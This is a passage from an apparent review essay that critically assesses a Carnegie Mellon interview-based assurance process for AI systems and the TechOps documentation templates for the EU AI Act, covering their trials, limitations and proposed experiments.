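| 3, intermediate | It also explored some simple non-AI alternatives, in limited depth | Strong reason to think AI would beat present practice, and some reason to think it would beat simple alternatives |
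| 4, industry-leading | It explored enough non-AI alternatives in great depth | Strong reason to think AI would beat both |

The bank scores 2 for process. In a trial, the model was faster than the loan officers and predicted defaults better, but the bank has no evidence about simpler options, so it also scores 2 for outcomes. Following the template, the assurer uses the matrix's own words to recommend what would raise the bank to level 3, which here means trying some simple alternatives, such as a points table that officers complete by hand.

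The assurer then rates the whole stage on a different scale. A 1 means the assurer had too little access, a 2 that the work falls below the industry's baseline, a 3 that it meets the baseline, and a 4 that it meets best practice. The weakest score in a stage decides that stage's rating. If the bank's other scores at this stage are all 2 or higher, the stage gets a 3, but a single "lagging" score would reduce it to a 2. The weakest stage sets the rating for the whole system.

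This rule prevents a company from making up for a neglected risk with excellent paperwork. But a full assessment has 82 scores, and if each had a 2% chance of being "lagging", independently of the others, about 81% of systems would get an overall rating of 2. A reader would therefore learn more from the ratings for each stage than from the overall one.

The levels also leave much to the assurer's judgement, including what separates "limited" from "great" depth. Kim and colleagues do not report whether two assurers would give the same system the same scores. Two of the researchers compared their analyses of three interview transcripts and largely agreed, but they were identifying themes, not scoring maturity.

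In the paper's appendix, the row on whether the team used stakeholders' input at this stage is plainly wrong. It says the team has failed to incorporate some of the input at level 2, most of it at level 3, and all of it at level 4. The authors evidently meant the reverse, which is what they wrote in the matching row for deployment. An assurer who copied the wording into a report, following the template's instructions, would advise the bank to ignore more of its loan officers' input.

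### The two trials

Two members of the research team acted as the assurers. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

| | Document tagging | Housing allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm with more than 1,000 employees | Public agency with more than 1,000 employees |
| Purpose | Apply standard tags to speed up later processing | Improve how the agency allocates housing resources |
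| Status | Already decommissioned | In testing and validation |
| People interviewed | A leader, a designer, a developer, and one person who was both developer and deployer | A leader, three end-users, and three people who each worked as designer, developer and deployer |
| Groups left out | End-users and people affected by the tool | People in need of housing |

The tagging tool failed for reasons an accuracy test would not have revealed. According to the leader, the firm built it partly because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the project was technically feasible, and the team hadn't adequately consulted the employees whose work it was meant to support. The designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

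In the housing project, an end-user wanted concrete information about the results of the model's output but had no way to get it. This gap is serious because staff who can't see the results of an allocation can't tell whether the model is helping.

Both projects had also lost knowledge as people left. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and the leader interviewed about the tagging tool had joined only after the modelling ran into trouble. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend outside assurance as early as possible, ideally while an organisation is deciding whether to build a system. They argue that this would have made the tagging tool's failure cheaper. That is plausible, but the firm's leaders had already gone ahead on little evidence, so an assurer's warning would have helped only if they were willing to act on it.

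The paper doesn't rate the maturity of either system or make recommendations to either organisation. The researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from the projects, so they mainly tested the part of the process that relies on interviews. They point out that outsiders often struggle to get such material unless a law requires it. Under their rules, an assurer who couldn't rate the outcomes would have to give both systems a 1 for inadequate access.

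### What was hard to apply

Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions. One of the housing agency's end-users understood the process in theory but found it so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted they had been helpful. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. The researchers conclude that assurers need training in rephrasing questions for different people and must settle what everyone means by words such as "harm", "data" and "AI system".

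The published protocol needs some of this adaptation before anyone else can use it. One question for leaders is still about why they began work on a system for homelessness. The protocol also has specific questions for leaders and designers about the value proposition, but only the general ones for end-users. An assurer with little time could therefore miss a problem with the value proposition like the one in the tagging project, where end-users were best placed to say that nobody wanted the tool.

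The time required is another obstacle. The 11 interviews took between 11 and 22 hours, not counting analysis. Participants suggested using the process only for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they don't know well, and replacing some interviews with emails. Email would save time, but an assurer might not get an admission like the designer's in writing.

### What two experts thought

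The researchers also interviewed two experts, a data scientist and a director, both from large financial services companies, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. Each 90-minute interview began with a presentation of about ten minutes, followed by a discussion of the process.

The data scientist and the director both thought the process was sound and that professionals could learn it easily. They expected it to make organisations more open about their AI. They knew of comparable internal processes, but none for outside assurers. The data scientist, however, found the definitions of designers and deployers too broad for some settings. The director said that real projects often return to earlier stages, and that someone must keep the maturity matrix up to date as AI development changes.

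These opinions are useful for finding gaps, but they are weak evidence of usability because neither expert had used the process. Two people from one industry also can't speak for assurers in general. Banks already have formal procedures for managing model risk, and participants gave similar reasons for finding the process familiar. An assurer hired by a small charity might find the process much harder.

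### How far the evidence goes

Kim and colleagues call their results early evidence and acknowledge that the sample is small. The trials show that the interviews can reveal problems at several stages of a project, including ones that technical tests would miss. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the process is effective, which is a stronger claim.

The main difficulty is that the trials didn't compare the process with a review that followed no protocol. An experienced consultant who spent two hours with the tagging tool's designer might well have heard the same complaint without one. The researchers concede that one-off expert reviews may uncover similar issues, but argue that a standard process has other advantages, such as letting people compare systems, though nobody has yet used it to do so.

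The people who designed the process also ran the trials, so they knew what each question was for and had a stake in the result. They used interviews from the tagging trial to write the first maturity matrix, then revised the protocol before they went to the housing agency. That was a sensible way to develop a tool, but it means that only the housing trial tested a nearly finished version. The tagging project had also already failed, so everyone involved had the benefit of hindsight.

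### A test with known faults

An experiment much shorter than the long randomised study the researchers have in mind could test whether the process helps assurers find faults:

1. Specialists prepare files on six invented AI projects, with data, code, test results and documents. They plant ten faults in each, from a weak reason for using AI to the lack of a plan for switching the system off.
2. Actors learn the parts of the project's staff. Some faults, such as a leader's wish to look modern, should come out only in conversation.
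3. Researchers assign professional assurers at random to three groups. One uses the Carnegie Mellon process, another uses its usual methods, and the last gets a one-page list of lifecycle stages. All have the same time and access.
4. Graders who don't know which group an assurer was in count the faults found and the false alarms, and judge whether the recommendations would solve the problems.

The group with the one-page list would show whether the detailed protocol and matrix help more than a simple reminder to look at every stage. The specialists who choose the faults should not have worked on the maturity matrix, or they might plant the problems it lists. They could take the faults from documented failures.

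False alarms matter because a process that prompts assurers on 41 subjects could lead them to report faults in all 41. An assurer who finds six real faults and reports four false ones is probably more useful than one who finds seven and reports 40 false ones.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose assurers using their usual methods find four of the ten faults on average, with a standard deviation of two, and those using the process find 5.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1.5², or 28, assurers. With 30 in each group, five could examine each project, and researchers could also check whether those using the maturity matrix gave the same project similar scores.

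An assurance process is effective only if it finds faults and the organisation acts on them, and an organisation may ignore the report. A large company could test whether its teams act on reports by randomly assigning new AI projects to assurance either before building starts or just before launch. It could then compare how many projects teams changed or cancelled in each group, how much they had spent by then, and how many problems appeared after launch. This would also test the claim that early assurance is worth more.

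### Documentation templates for the EU AI Act

An assurer can't score a project's outcomes if its developers have kept poor records. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates for keeping better ones, based on the EU AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation covering matters such as their purpose, design, data, tests, risk management and monitoring after launch.

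Datasets, models and complete applications each have their own template. A team that builds an application refers to the existing documents for its models and data, so each team describes only its own work. Each finished version of a document stays unchanged, so a reader can reconstruct what the system was like on an earlier date.

The researchers interviewed 15 people about using the templates and fitting them into their work. Most were researchers or developers in industry, and two were legal scholars. Only the legal scholars knew about the Act's documentation requirements. The researchers revised the templates three times, as Lucaj and colleagues explain in an extended version of the paper.

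| What users said | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Eight worried about entering the same information in several templates | Colour-coded the parts of the application template that come from the other two |
| Some developers saw no reason to record details such as training settings | Added explanations and examples, including a loan model that becomes unfair because its developers tuned it only for overall performance |
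| Some didn't know how to protect trade secrets or describe work done by others | Set out what the Act requires, with examples such as naming the type of model but not the method used to refine it |
| People from different professions lacked a common language, and responsibilities were unclear | Added notes that match each legal requirement to the technical work it covers |
| Seven feared that the templates would overwhelm someone with a single task | Made it possible to automate the documentation |

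The changes address what users said, which is better evidence of careful design than an expert's general approval. But several of them added text to templates that nearly half the users already feared were too much. Automation can fill in training settings and test scores, but a person still has to explain why the system is safe for its intended use. Lucaj and colleagues accept that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

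They also tried the templates on three real cases. Two come from an online retailer that estimates customers' measurements from photos to recommend clothing sizes. The dataset document shows that most of the customers pictured have light skin, so a developer who reuses the data should check how well their system works for people with darker skin. The model document reports that the software that traces a customer's outline works less well for some body shapes. Even for those shapes, its average error was smaller than the typical error of a trained person with a tape measure. The difference is still a reason for developers to test the whole system, because later steps could magnify a small error.

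The application template describes a system that monitors building sites for hazards, such as workers without protective equipment. The paper reports less about what this document revealed. It says the exercise clarified the system's data flows, limits and risks, but it does not identify any specific fault that anyone found or fixed.

Unlike the invented examples in many papers, these cases show that the templates can hold useful information about real systems, but not that an ordinary developer could produce it. Loosley, the second author, was also lead author on the study behind the skin-tone dataset, so the team knew unusually well what to write.

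Five users found the templates easier to follow than existing ones, but the researchers didn't measure how long people took or how many mistakes they made. They could ask one group of developers to document a system with the original version and another group to document the same system with the final one, then have a lawyer check the results against the Act. That would show whether the added guidance makes up for the added length.

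The evidence still lacks the most important readers, auditors and regulators. The researchers set out to recruit people such as engineers, lawyers and auditors, but no participant's stated role is auditor or regulator. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so companies that adopt the templates now can't know whether the authorities will consider the completed documents sufficient.
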